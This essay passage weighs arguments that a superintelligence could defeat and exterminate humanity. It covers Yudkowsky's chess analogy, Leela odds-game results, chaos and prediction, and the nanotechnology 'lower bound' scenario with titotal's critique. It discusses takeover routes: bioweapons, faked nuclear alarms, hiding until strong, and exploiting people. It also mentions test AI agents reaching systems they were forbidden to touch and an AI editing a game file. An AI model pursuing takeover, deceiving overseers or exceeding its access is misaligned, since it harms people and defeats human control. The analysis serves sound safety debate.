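Suppose, for illustration, that in each position Yudkowsky assigns 5% of his probability to moves that are serious blunders, because he can't tell them from good moves. Kasparov can tell, so he hardly ever plays them. RYK picks its moves at random according to Yudkowsky's probabilities, so it blunders about once every twenty turns. Its chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder is 0.95^40, or about 13%.

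One commenter thought the example was inconsistent. Yudkowsky had written that RYK would sometimes play dreadful moves that Kasparov never would. But if he was sure Kasparov would never play a move, he should have given it a probability of zero, and RYK would never play it either. The complaint is fair for the particular opening move Yudkowsky mentioned, but it doesn't affect the general point, because he can only give zero to blunders he recognises.

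Another commenter suggested replacing Yudkowsky's guesses about Kasparov's moves with Kasparov's own. The resulting machine would probably be extremely strong, because Kasparov would give bad moves very little probability. A player who had solved chess completely would play just as well if randomised in this way. How much weaker the random player is than the real one therefore depends on how much the forecaster doesn't know.

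A surprising move strengthens whichever belief about the opponent you started with, so you need some other reason for that belief. Yudkowsky writes that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. A commenter replied that the reverse happens with an opponent who moves at random. Each surprising move is probably a stupid one, so you become more confident that you will win.

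Yudkowsky accepts this for AI systems too. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), he calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, usually because it is smarter than we are. But he says an AI that is less competent than a person overall might also be uncontainable if it searches among strategies that people find hard to think about, and that most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things could be seen this way. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result for AI safety. Even if the result holds, it concerns only what people can foresee, and they can't infer from it who will win.

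### Predictable endings without intelligence

Commenters on the 2008 essays also pointed out that many mindless processes have predictable outcomes even though their intermediate steps are unpredictable. For example, a pinball bounces unpredictably but ends up in the hole at the bottom. In *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later repost of the essay, a commenter noted that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but close to half of many tosses will be heads.

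The best reply in those discussions is that someone who knows the probability of each bounce of a pinball or toss of a coin can combine them to predict the outcome. This doesn't work for Kasparov, because Yudkowsky's probabilities for Kasparov's moves are the same as for RYK's, but the outcomes are different. Predicting Kasparov's win also requires knowing that he is trying to win and is good at it.

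A third commenter compared Kasparov to a thermostat. If you set one to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather. On this view, we can predict the result of unknown actions because the system adjusts its actions to produce that result. We only need to know that the system is able to do this, and we know from Kasparov's track record that he beats ordinary masters.

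### Who makes the argument now

Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess comparison in the online supplement to their 2025 book, on the page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They answer that it is impossible in some respects but not all. They couldn't predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish 17, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They extend this to AI systems that steer the real world, arguing that as these get smarter, it becomes harder to predict exactly what they will do but easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

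Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, also thinks the method hardly matters. In an interview reported in RNZ's *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025), he said that if AI was going to take over, there were "so many ways they could do it" and that he didn't want to speculate about which it would choose.

A few weeks later, Hinton did speculate briefly on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. He said that a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people would probably use something biological, since that wouldn't affect the AI. The host, Steven Bartlett, asked whether it could instead turn countries against each other with a false warning of a nuclear attack. Hinton agreed, then said that there were so many ways for a superintelligence to get rid of us that it was "not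 worth speculating about".

His reason was partly practical. He thinks nothing could stop a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people, so research should aim to prevent it from ever wanting to. He treats premises 4 and 6 as more or less settled and wants people to work on 2 and 5. But he often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe us out, far below Yudkowsky's estimate. He says his number is just a gut feeling and calls Yudkowsky's certainty extreme. So someone can think the method is unimportant and still think extinction probably won't happen.

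Hinton's remark and the chess comparison are different arguments, though people often conflate them. "So many ways" is about the number of methods, and the earlier example showed that a long list can give weaker support than it seems to when the methods share an obstacle. The chess comparison is about the player's ability, so it would apply even if only one method worked, provided that the superintelligence could find it.

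### What the inference needs

It is safe to bet on Stockfish because we know its goal and the rules, it has a measured record of strength, and it starts from a position that it can win. The takeover argument supports some of the corresponding claims about AI and assumes the others.

The rules of chess set a player's goal, but the developers of a misaligned superintelligence might not be able to name its goals. Under premise 3, control is useful for almost any goal, so we don't have to know which one the system has. This is an argument, not an observation, but if it's right, we can predict that the system would try to gain control. Predicting extinction also requires premise 5, which the chess comparison doesn't support.

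Both chess players know all the rules, whereas people know much of physics but not every fact that a superintelligence might use. Yudkowsky's example in *Cognitive uncontainability* is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand a plan to run river water over the surfaces, but wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable if it can win with options like this, which we couldn't invent or even understand in advance.

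The example shows convincingly that workable methods can lie outside what people can imagine, but not that a workable method exists for every purpose. The same person might have hoped for a wheel that turns forever without being pushed, and a thousand years of discoveries have made it clearer that no such wheel is possible. Facts we don't know can rule out methods as well as make them possible. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes a related point with the slogan "superintelligence is not omnipotence", noting that known physics limits how much a superintelligence could surprise us.

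Stockfish has a record of a great many games, but no superintelligence has existed, so there is no record to judge one by. The AI's superiority in the takeover argument is true by definition, since premise 1 is about a system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. That's fine in a conditional argument, but it means nobody can say whether the AI's advantage is closer to 400 rating points or 4,000, or how much a point would matter in a conflict between an AI and humanity.

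People do use past results to predict contests that have never taken place. The same post on forecasting describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters work together on one move a day against AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play in under 24 hours. The post's author would bet his life savings on AlphaZero. That bet seems sensible, but it is about chess, where AlphaZero already has a record. For a similar bet on a superintelligence to be sound, its skill at the tasks in its definition would have to carry over to a task that nobody has ever performed.

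However, a superintelligence might not need to be better at everything. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes chess positions that people can easily see are drawn but Stockfish misjudges. Stockfish still beats everyone, because it is far stronger in the positions that come up in games. So one thing that an AI does badly wouldn't show that it would lose.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* points out that even an amateur could beat a superintelligence that started a chess game with only a king and pawns. Yudkowsky and Soares address the AI's starting position in their chapter "We'd Lose." According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter covers how an AI could threaten anyone while it's stuck inside a computer and whether it would need a long time to develop decisive technology.

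"A position that it can win" has a fairly weak meaning in chess. Most experts believe chess would end in a draw if both sides played perfectly, so Stockfish wins because its opponents make mistakes. A superintelligence trying to take control could benefit from human mistakes in the same way. The comparison is therefore quite helpful for premise 4, which is about a contest between two sides.

The chess comparison helps less with premise 6. On the slow branch of Grace's argument, the AI has already won the contest and has a very good position. But winning from there means killing everyone, so saying that the AI can win is the same as saying that some method would work, which premise 6 was supposed to establish. The comparison gives good reason to think that a superintelligence would find a workable method if there were one, including one that people had missed. Whether there is one depends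 on facts about the world, such as how hard it is to reach people in remote places. This question doesn't arise in chess, because people have won from the ordinary starting position millions of times.

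## Where the chess comparison may fail

Stockfish and its opponent start with the same pieces, but a new superintelligence would start with no army or factories, running on computers that people own and can switch off. Some critics think the comparison with chess fails for this reason, because a large enough advantage at the start beats any amount of skill. Others point out that nobody knows all the rules of the real world, or argue that the world is too chaotic for anyone to plan a victory.

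### Playing without a queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. He saw no point in discussing the details of a fight that the amateur couldn't expect to win. The blogger titotal tested this claim using chess played at *odds*, where a much stronger player starts with one or more pieces missing to make the game more even.

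titotal is an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, and played Stockfish 14 at the strongest setting on the chess website Lichess. From the normal starting position, their ratings imply that titotal would win about one game in 1.3 million. The odds games went very differently:

- When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten.
- When it started without its two bishops, titotal won about half.
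- When it started without a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.
- When it started without a knight, titotal lost every game.

titotal's plan in the queen games was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces whenever possible. Chess players often count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. At the start, titotal had 39 points to Stockfish's 30, which is 30% more. If each side lost all its bishops and knights, titotal would have 27 points to 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less, because a rook sits in the corner for most of the opening. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead.

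titotal concludes that a victory for intelligence over resources isn't obvious, since the reasoning Miles used would also have predicted that Stockfish could win without its queen. titotal admits that the experiment can't tell us how big a head start people would need against an AI. Secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the cleverer side. But if people discovered the AI early, it might face the combined armies of the world while still relying on people for electricity.

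The forum post whose author would bet his savings on AlphaZero makes a similar argument using arithmetic:

1. AlphaZero's rating is about 3500.
2. An advantage of one pawn is worth about 200 rating points, according to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman.
3. Losing its queen should therefore bring AlphaZero down to about 1500. (This counts the queen as ten pawns.)
4. A grandmaster rated 2500 would be 1000 points ahead, which gives an expected score above 0.99.

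The post's author infers that even superhuman skill can't make up for a missing queen.

### Engines built for odds

Several people who commented on titotal's experiment said that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It picks its moves as if the other player will always find the best reply. This works well in an equal game, but it gives little weight to traps that would catch a weak player but not a perfect one. Strong humans do set such traps. One commenter pointed to Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, who reached a rating of 2500 on chess.com while giving away his queen in every game. The commenters predicted that an engine designed for odds games would do far better than Stockfish had.

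*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) shows that a chess engine playing at a handicap can do worse when it searches longer, and presents a solution. Joshi used Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero that spends most of its search on the continuations that look best for whichever side is to move. Playing without a queen against a fixed opponent, Leela won 23% of its games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% when it examined 800, but only 25% at 20,000. With a longer search, it played more like an ordinary engine, preparing for replies that its opponent would never have found.

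Joshi's version stops improving the opponent's replies after a set number of visits to a position. It then samples them in the proportions it has found so far, mistakes included, and keeps improving only its own moves. With this change, Leela won 37%, 58% and 82% of its games at the same three settings.

The engine's developers had already trained a version of Leela on games in which it started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Before this training, the grandmaster David Navara had comfortably beaten Leela at knight odds. The new version won an unofficial match against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

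Leela then played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. According to Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, the games would start at ten minutes per player plus five seconds a move, and Liang could ask to change the time control after every two games. He played ten of the fourteen games at three minutes plus two seconds, losing six and drawing four. Of the other four, he won one and drew three.

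Nakamura also played Leela in 2025 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He drew a very fast match in which Leela started without a queen, lost 14 to 2 when it started without a knight, and lost 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook. He had expected the missing rook to help him more than it did.

People do much better when they have time to think. In January 2025 Leela played its first knight-odds match at a slow time control, against Joel Benjamin, a former US champion who had advised IBM on Deep Blue. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), each player would have an hour plus 30 seconds a move, though Leela would play almost instantly. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes an update in which Benjamin led 4 to 3 before the last game.

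Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a larger test that November, which gave the humans 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played 31 games without a rook against people rated from 1900 to 2463. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, while playing up to a dozen games at once on a home computer. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97%, on a measure that compares a player's moves with Stockfish's.

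| Human opponent | Leela's handicap | Human's time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Fast | 3–7 |
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
| Jerusalem players, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 22–9 |
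| Xiong, by March 2026 | Queen, for the human's knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | 14–20 |

The last match in the table was part of a public challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela played without its queen, and its opponents played without one knight. The first strong titled player to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive games would win $300. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, came out ahead, and he lost more games than he won on his first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

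### Guessing a stronger player's limits

The grandmaster Nikita Petrov won 21 games, drew 15 and lost 79 playing Black online against the engine Leela without its queen, according to the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. The AlphaZero argument predicted that a grandmaster would easily beat a top engine that had no queen. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, a person has to be almost as strong as an international master (the title below grandmaster) to break even.

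The prediction may still be right for slow games. According to estimates in the same account of the Jerusalem tournament, a player rated 2400 with plenty of time would be an even match for Leela without a rook, and a missing queen is about twice as big a handicap. A grandmaster rated 2500 should therefore comfortably beat Leela without a queen.

Converting missing pieces into rating points can underestimate or overestimate an engine's strength. At 200 points a pawn, an engine rated 3500 should play like a 2500 without a rook and like a 2900 without a knight. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela without a rook did about as well as a player rated 2900 would. In slow games without a knight, its estimated strength is only 2600. The conversion was therefore about 400 points too low for the blitz games and 300 too high for the slow games, depending largely on how long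 the human had to think.

Other guesses were too low. Three days before Benjamin lost a game to Leela, an international master, judging by an older version, gave it "very slim chances" of winning any. Someone in another online discussion guessed that people would reliably beat an engine that started without its queen, even if a company spent trillions of dollars training it. When other commenters told him about Leela, he said that top players could beat it and that he could beat a god who was missing a queen and a knight.

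titotal's games therefore show where Stockfish's limit was, but Stockfish wasn't built for odds, and a differently designed engine did far better with the same pieces. This is a good reason for people to distrust their own sense of what a superintelligence couldn't do from a weak position. It doesn't mean there is no limit. Xiong beat Leela, and nearly everyone in these discussions agrees that a large enough handicap defeats any player. As one commenter noted, the difficulty is that nobody has a good sense of how large it has to be.

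It isn't obvious whether a conflict with an AI would be more like blitz or slow chess. Another commenter observed that chess players take turns, so a fast thinker still has to wait for a slow one. Outside chess, a fast AI could make many moves for each of ours, except when it had to wait for physical experiments.

An AI in a weak position could also behave well and wait for a better one, whereas Stockfish has to play from whatever position it gets. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh a takeover attempt against its alternatives, and it might decide not to try. If it waited until it already controlled industry, people would be in the weaker position.

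Some critics reject the idea of a match between two players. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* objects to treating AI as something like a separate species, and regards it as a tool that people can and should keep control of. This is an objection to the early premises of the takeover argument, because an AI that stays a tool never becomes an opponent. The comparison may also overestimate humanity by treating it as a single player, since people, unlike chess pieces, sometimes change sides. A commenter on titotal's post described humanity as a collection of separate agents whom an AI could exploit one at a time.

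### When nobody knows all the rules

Chess players know every legal move, but in the real world neither people nor an AI would have a complete list.

Defenders of the takeover argument think the differences between chess and the real world favor the AI. Beyond a low level, extra skill makes no difference in tic-tac-toe. They argue that it matters more in chess and even more in go. If the trend continues, it should matter most in the real world, where there are vastly more possible actions than in any board game. One commenter compared humans to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and keeps forgetting half the rules. An AI might also do things that its opponents hadn't thought of as moves. Another commenter suggested that a superintelligence told to win without its queen could edit the file that records where the pieces are. AI agents under test in 2026 reached outside systems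 that they weren't supposed to touch, though this is weak evidence about whether an AI could find a physical method of killing people.

Critics reply that if nobody knows the rules, the AI doesn't know them either. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games against itself, which was possible because a computer can apply the rules of chess exactly. No computer can do this for the whole world, so a superintelligence would have to discover some of the rules by experiment. The forum post about AlphaZero gives the example of a superintelligence asked to design a fusion power plant. Its author expects the AI to run imperfect simulations, use them to choose experiments and improve the design step by step, as human engineers do. He also notes that AlphaZero mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and that it found no secret shortcut to winning.

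The fusion example is more persuasive than the one about openings. People had studied chess for centuries knowing all the rules, so it isn't surprising that they had already found the good openings. They have never had complete knowledge of biology or engineering, and they still find new shortcuts in both.

People can also change some of the rules, which a chess player can't do. One commenter on titotal's post argued that human institutions would be easy to bring down, citing Nazi Germany's plan to flood Britain with forged banknotes. Another replied that the British government could have issued more secure notes and used tax and bank records to restore people's savings. Governments have made bigger changes, such as giving up the gold standard. Changing the rules only works as a defence if people notice the attack and still have enough control to respond, so it protects them better before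 a takeover than after one.

When neither side knows the rules, the side that learns faster has the advantage. That should be the superintelligence, if it can run experiments. But an AI that is hiding from people can't run many, so unknown rules help it much more once it no longer has to hide.

A strong player that knows the rules can also misjudge a position, as Stockfish does with some drawn positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* discusses one kind, the *fortress*, in which one side has extra pieces but can't break through. In the post's example, Stockfish rates White as winning until its search nears the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game. The author once spent hours with a friend on a puzzle they thought was a draw, and after they played through the moves, the engine also evaluated it as a draw.

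People can sometimes exploit this sort of weakness. In the forum thread about Nakamura's matches, an amateur describes playing fourteen blitz games against Leela, which played without a rook. He drew five, some of them by blocking the position with his pawns and moving his king back and forth, and lost the other nine. His score of 2.5 out of 14 was respectable for an amateur, since Nakamura scored only 4.5 out of 14.

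The Stockfish post draws the opposite lesson. Fortresses are rare, and comments on the post explain that developers have mostly left the problem alone because fixing it wouldn't win enough games to justify the extra complexity. The author expects that an AI could take control of the world despite similar gaps in its abilities.

That seems right about control. But extinction allows no exceptions, so the AI would be like Stockfish having to win every game, including those with fortresses. A weakness that hardly affects Stockfish's rating could then matter a great deal.

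### Chaos and prediction

The last section used pinball as an example of a process with unpredictable steps but a known ending. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses the game to argue that some things are unpredictable for any intelligence, however great. It simplifies pinball to a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. The disks have a radius of R = 2 cm and are L = 5 cm apart. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing for as long as possible.

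Suppose two balls start on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart.

1. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, so they bounce off in slightly different directions. The angle between their new paths is at least 2*d*/R.
2. They travel at least a distance L before they reach the next disk. By then they are at least 2L*d*/R apart.
3. Since 2L/R is 5, the distance between them grows at least fivefold with every bounce.
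4. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million.

If the balls start one atom's width apart, they end up 2.4 cm apart. This is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it completely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from positioning a ball much more precisely than this, so nobody can predict its path for more than 12 bounces. Better equipment helps little before that limit, because making the starting position a million times more precise adds fewer than nine bounces to the prediction.

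Systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially are called *chaotic*. Weather is chaotic, and Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, simulations predict it less well than historical averages do. They think that some human behaviour is probably unpredictable for the same reason, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over long periods. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which an AI confined to a computer makes one clever remark. The remark slightly changes the listener's tone of voice in their next conversation and sets off a chain of events that no human could have foreseen.

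Chaos is a strong objection to stories like that one, but Heninger and Johnson don't claim that it makes intelligence useless. The average behaviour of a chaotic system is often predictable even when its exact path is not. They also say nobody yet knows how far chaos in individual brain cells affects what a person does.

The main reply is that an agent can control something without predicting it far ahead. Heninger himself describes professional pinball players doing this. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so it spends little time among the disks. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits their skill. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that control usually means avoiding unpredictable situations. Another commenter, on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expects that a superintelligence asked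 for a plan would choose one that didn't require predicting unpredictable things.

Feedback helps even when chaos is unavoidable. Suppose a player could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the player would correct it again. The player could keep the ball close to that path far beyond 12 bounces, even though they could never have predicted its whole path at the start.

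*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes John von Neumann's remark, "What we cannot predict, we shall control." The post gives the real example of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. It swings chaotically, but shaking it fast enough can hold it upright.

The post also objects that if chaos made planning nearly impossible, people couldn't plan either. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage, a critic would have to show that people have already found most of the patterns that make planning possible. According to the post, there is no good reason to assume this, especially since most people expect science to keep making progress. This convincingly answers the claim that chaos rules out a takeover, but it leaves open how large the superintelligence's advantage would be.

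Feedback helps only if there is time to see what happened and act on it. A commenter on titotal's post argued that in a very uncertain world, greater intelligence helps on average over a long time but might not decide a single contest. This is a real problem for an AI that has to kill everyone before they can respond, because it gets one attempt, and the outcome depends on how billions of people behave in a situation that has never occurred. The problem is much smaller if the AI already has control and can try again.

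## Named methods as lower-bound examples

The chess comparison gives good reason to think that a superintelligence would find a workable way to kill everyone if one exists, but it can't show that one exists. A single feasible example would be enough to show that, and many people who name a method offer it for this purpose. They claim that a superintelligence could use the method, not that it would, and that if it did something else, it would be because it had found something better.

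Such an example is a *lower bound*, meaning the least that a superintelligence could do. If we watch somebody lift 100 kg, we know that they can lift at least 100 kg, and we don't need to know how much more they could manage. Applied to methods of killing, the argument goes like this:

1. A certain method of killing everyone is feasible for a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence would find that method or a better one.
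3. A superintelligence would therefore have at least one workable method, so the method premise is true.

The conclusion follows from the premises. A superintelligence would presumably find the method, since people have already thought of it and written it down, and the system would be much better than people at every cognitive task. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the method is feasible, which is a claim about physics, biology and engineering that could be false. If the method isn't feasible, the argument gives the method premise no support, although the premise might still be true for some other reason.

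Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) applies the same reasoning to technology in general. Suppose somebody showed that a billion AI systems, each about as good as the top human experts, could invent a certain technology within a few years. A billion much smarter systems could surely do it too, even if nobody knows how to model them. The inference doesn't work in reverse, because the smarter systems might succeed even if the expert-level ones would fail.

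A method is feasible in the sense needed here only if it is physically possible, the AI can develop it from existing technology in the time available without people stopping it, and it would then kill everyone. A good argument for physical possibility may provide little evidence that the other conditions are met. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that liquid fuels could make a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder couldn't, but no rocket reached outer space until 41 years later. Epoch AI uses him as an example of how well this kind of calculation can work, while acknowledging that it picked a success.

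### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology

The best-known lower-bound example is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that Yudkowsky first published in June 2022. The example relies on molecular nanotechnology, an idea associated with Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Open Philanthropy describes very small mobile "assemblers" that would bond atoms into stable patterns and could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. They could also build more assemblers, so their numbers could grow exponentially.

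In Yudkowsky's example, an AI gets people to make the first tiny machines without knowing they are dealing with an AI. These build better machines, which copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this a "lower-bound model" of how a powerful enough intelligence would kill everyone. He writes that others have analysed lower bounds on what nanotechnology could do in some detail, and that these "are sufficient to carry the point".

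Yudkowsky is defending the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system could easily become powerful without depending on human infrastructure. The tiny machines in his example would kill people and also replace the factories and power stations that people run. This would remove an obstacle that several other methods share, which is that an AI needs people to keep its computers running.

Yudkowsky also mentions critics who used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes into which proteins fold, unless it already had computers the size of planets. He says people raise this objection less often now that AlphaFold 2, an AI system made by Google DeepMind, can predict the shapes of many proteins very accurately.

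His sarcasm is fair, because the critics were confident that a problem was too hard for a superintelligence, and an AI far below that level solved most of it. People should be more cautious about saying that an AI could never calculate something. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and no such collection exists for machines that nobody has built. Its success also removes only one doubt about the example, since an AI that could predict how proteins fold would still have to design the machines, get someone to make them and find out why the early ones didn't work.

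### What researchers had built

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated how close anyone had come to making such machines. titotal, whose odds games against Stockfish came up in the last section, works as a computational physicist and simulates materials at the scale of atoms, but isn't an expert on this particular technology.

"Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's name for the machines. titotal found no scientific papers that used the phrase and traced it to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. The closest real research is on *diamondoid mechanosynthesis*, building diamond-like structures by pushing atoms or molecules into place with a tiny tool. Researchers chose diamond-like materials for their strength and stiffness.

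The main project was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which started in the early 2000s. It aimed to design a factory, possibly desktop-sized, that would build large objects with every atom in its planned position. According to titotal, its leaders expected to finish three of their four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

As far as titotal could tell, every publication the collaboration listed was theoretical or computational. One typical paper simulated a tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool that small can't grip anything, so it has to form a chemical bond with its load and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. In the simulation, one version of the tool left the atoms on the surface only one time in five, and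 another never did. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also suggested that two tools would stick together if they met.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had publicly criticised the idea before joining the project, led the only team that did experiments. He told titotal that the team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Without clear images, researchers can't tell whether they have put an atom on the surface. The team moved to silicon, which is easier to work with, and managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s, and it never placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond. titotal calls this line of research fairly dead, though one commenter knew of two or three private companies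 still pursuing it.

Other kinds of nanotechnology have done better. Chemists have built "cars" out of single molecules, with a top speed of 300 nanometres an hour, or about the width of a finger every eight years. Another team used a tiny DNA robot to target tumours in mice. titotal thinks work based on biology is the most promising, because evolution has already produced complex machines that copy themselves.

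titotal guesses that nanofactories of the kind Drexler imagined are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Moriarty was equally sceptical about Yudkowsky's example and wrote, "Marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon."

All this is good evidence that people aren't close to building the machines. It also weakens the example as a lower bound, because the detailed analysis behind it was theoretical and the one attempt to start building on diamond got stuck at the stage of examining the surface. Yudkowsky had misjudged the difficulty before, guessing in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest.

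The evidence applies less directly to a superintelligence, because titotal's discussion of AI covers roughly the next decade and assumes that no AI rapidly improves itself. The method premise is about a system that is already superintelligent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* complained that this made most of the post irrelevant. titotal replied that the post was not meant to debunk AI risk as a whole, and asked what could count as evidence about a superintelligence's abilities if the physical difficulty of a task didn't.

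titotal's reply seems fair. The difficulties that Moriarty's team ran into came from diamond, and a superintelligence would have to deal with the same diamond. It might deal with it much better, so the question becomes how much better and how quickly.

### How quickly a superintelligence could do it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, put that question to titotal in the comments. He agreed that human science alone probably wouldn't produce this technology in our lifetimes. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could produce it in a few years. If they needed ten years or more, he thought, they would probably have better ways to take over. The two of them broke the problem into parts, and titotal gave answers to most of the same questions:

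| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Could a self-copying factory made of diamond-like material exist? | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Could one made of any material exist, and outdo living things? | About 95% | Over 95%, but by an unknown margin |
| If so, could a galaxy of superintelligences build it in a million years? | Of course | Almost certainly |
| Could a million superintelligences on Earth build it in a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

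Neither doubts that some kind of self-copying machine could outdo bacteria. Although both admitted that their numbers were guesses, the table shows that they disagree mainly about how long it would take to make one on Earth.

Kokotajlo also gave only about a 5% chance that the superintelligences' machines would be made of diamond-like material. This is an estimate of what the AI systems would choose, not of whether diamond would work. He thinks the best possible material would probably take far more research than one that was good enough, so the AI systems would choose something easier. A defender of a lower bound should expect that, but it means Yudkowsky's example is not the one Kokotajlo thinks feasible soonest.

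titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck. A Go program can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but an accurate simulation in quantum chemistry can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. In a laboratory, people have to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time. An AI that employed people would have to go at their pace, and an AI that wanted to replace them would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build. Kokotajlo replied that people would only serve as the AI's hands, so the work needn't go at a human pace. With an obedient nation to help, he thought an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most.

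This led titotal to ask whether someone in the obedient nation would warn the rest of the world. titotal also asked why the AI systems would need nanotechnology if they could control people's minds well enough to prevent such a warning.

Yudkowsky's example is impressive because an AI could supposedly start with little more than an internet connection. The more help we give the AI, the more believable it becomes that it could invent the machines, but an AI that commands a nation has already completed much of the takeover. Relying on that help makes the example less useful as a way for an AI to win from a weak position. Kokotajlo did say that he wasn't assuming secrecy, and relying on that help wouldn't be a problem on the slow branch of Grace's argument, since the AI could invent the machines after it had taken control.

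In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares separate whether a technology is possible from how long it would take to develop. Their page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* treats living things as feats of nanometre-scale engineering that can help people guess what a smarter-than-human AI might build. On speed, they say that superintelligences could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and that the need for physical tests probably wouldn't slow them down much.

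The claim of physical possibility is much safer when it starts from biology than from Drexler's designs, since bacteria exist and copy themselves. The claim about speed is harder to accept without details. Suppose a research project would take people one year of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. Thinking 10,000 times faster would cut the first year to less than an hour, but the project would still take just over a year. To finish much sooner, the AI would have to need fewer experiments, run many of them at the same time or find faster ones. It might well manage all of these. How much time this would save depends on the technology, so a general claim about thinking speed can't establish how soon the project would finish.

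Epoch AI found that, as of July 2026, people had rarely estimated how hard it would be to develop the technologies they expect from superhuman AI. It quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects that a vast population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI considers it fairly plausible that AI systems might improve very quickly once they automate AI research, which is the first part of such predictions.

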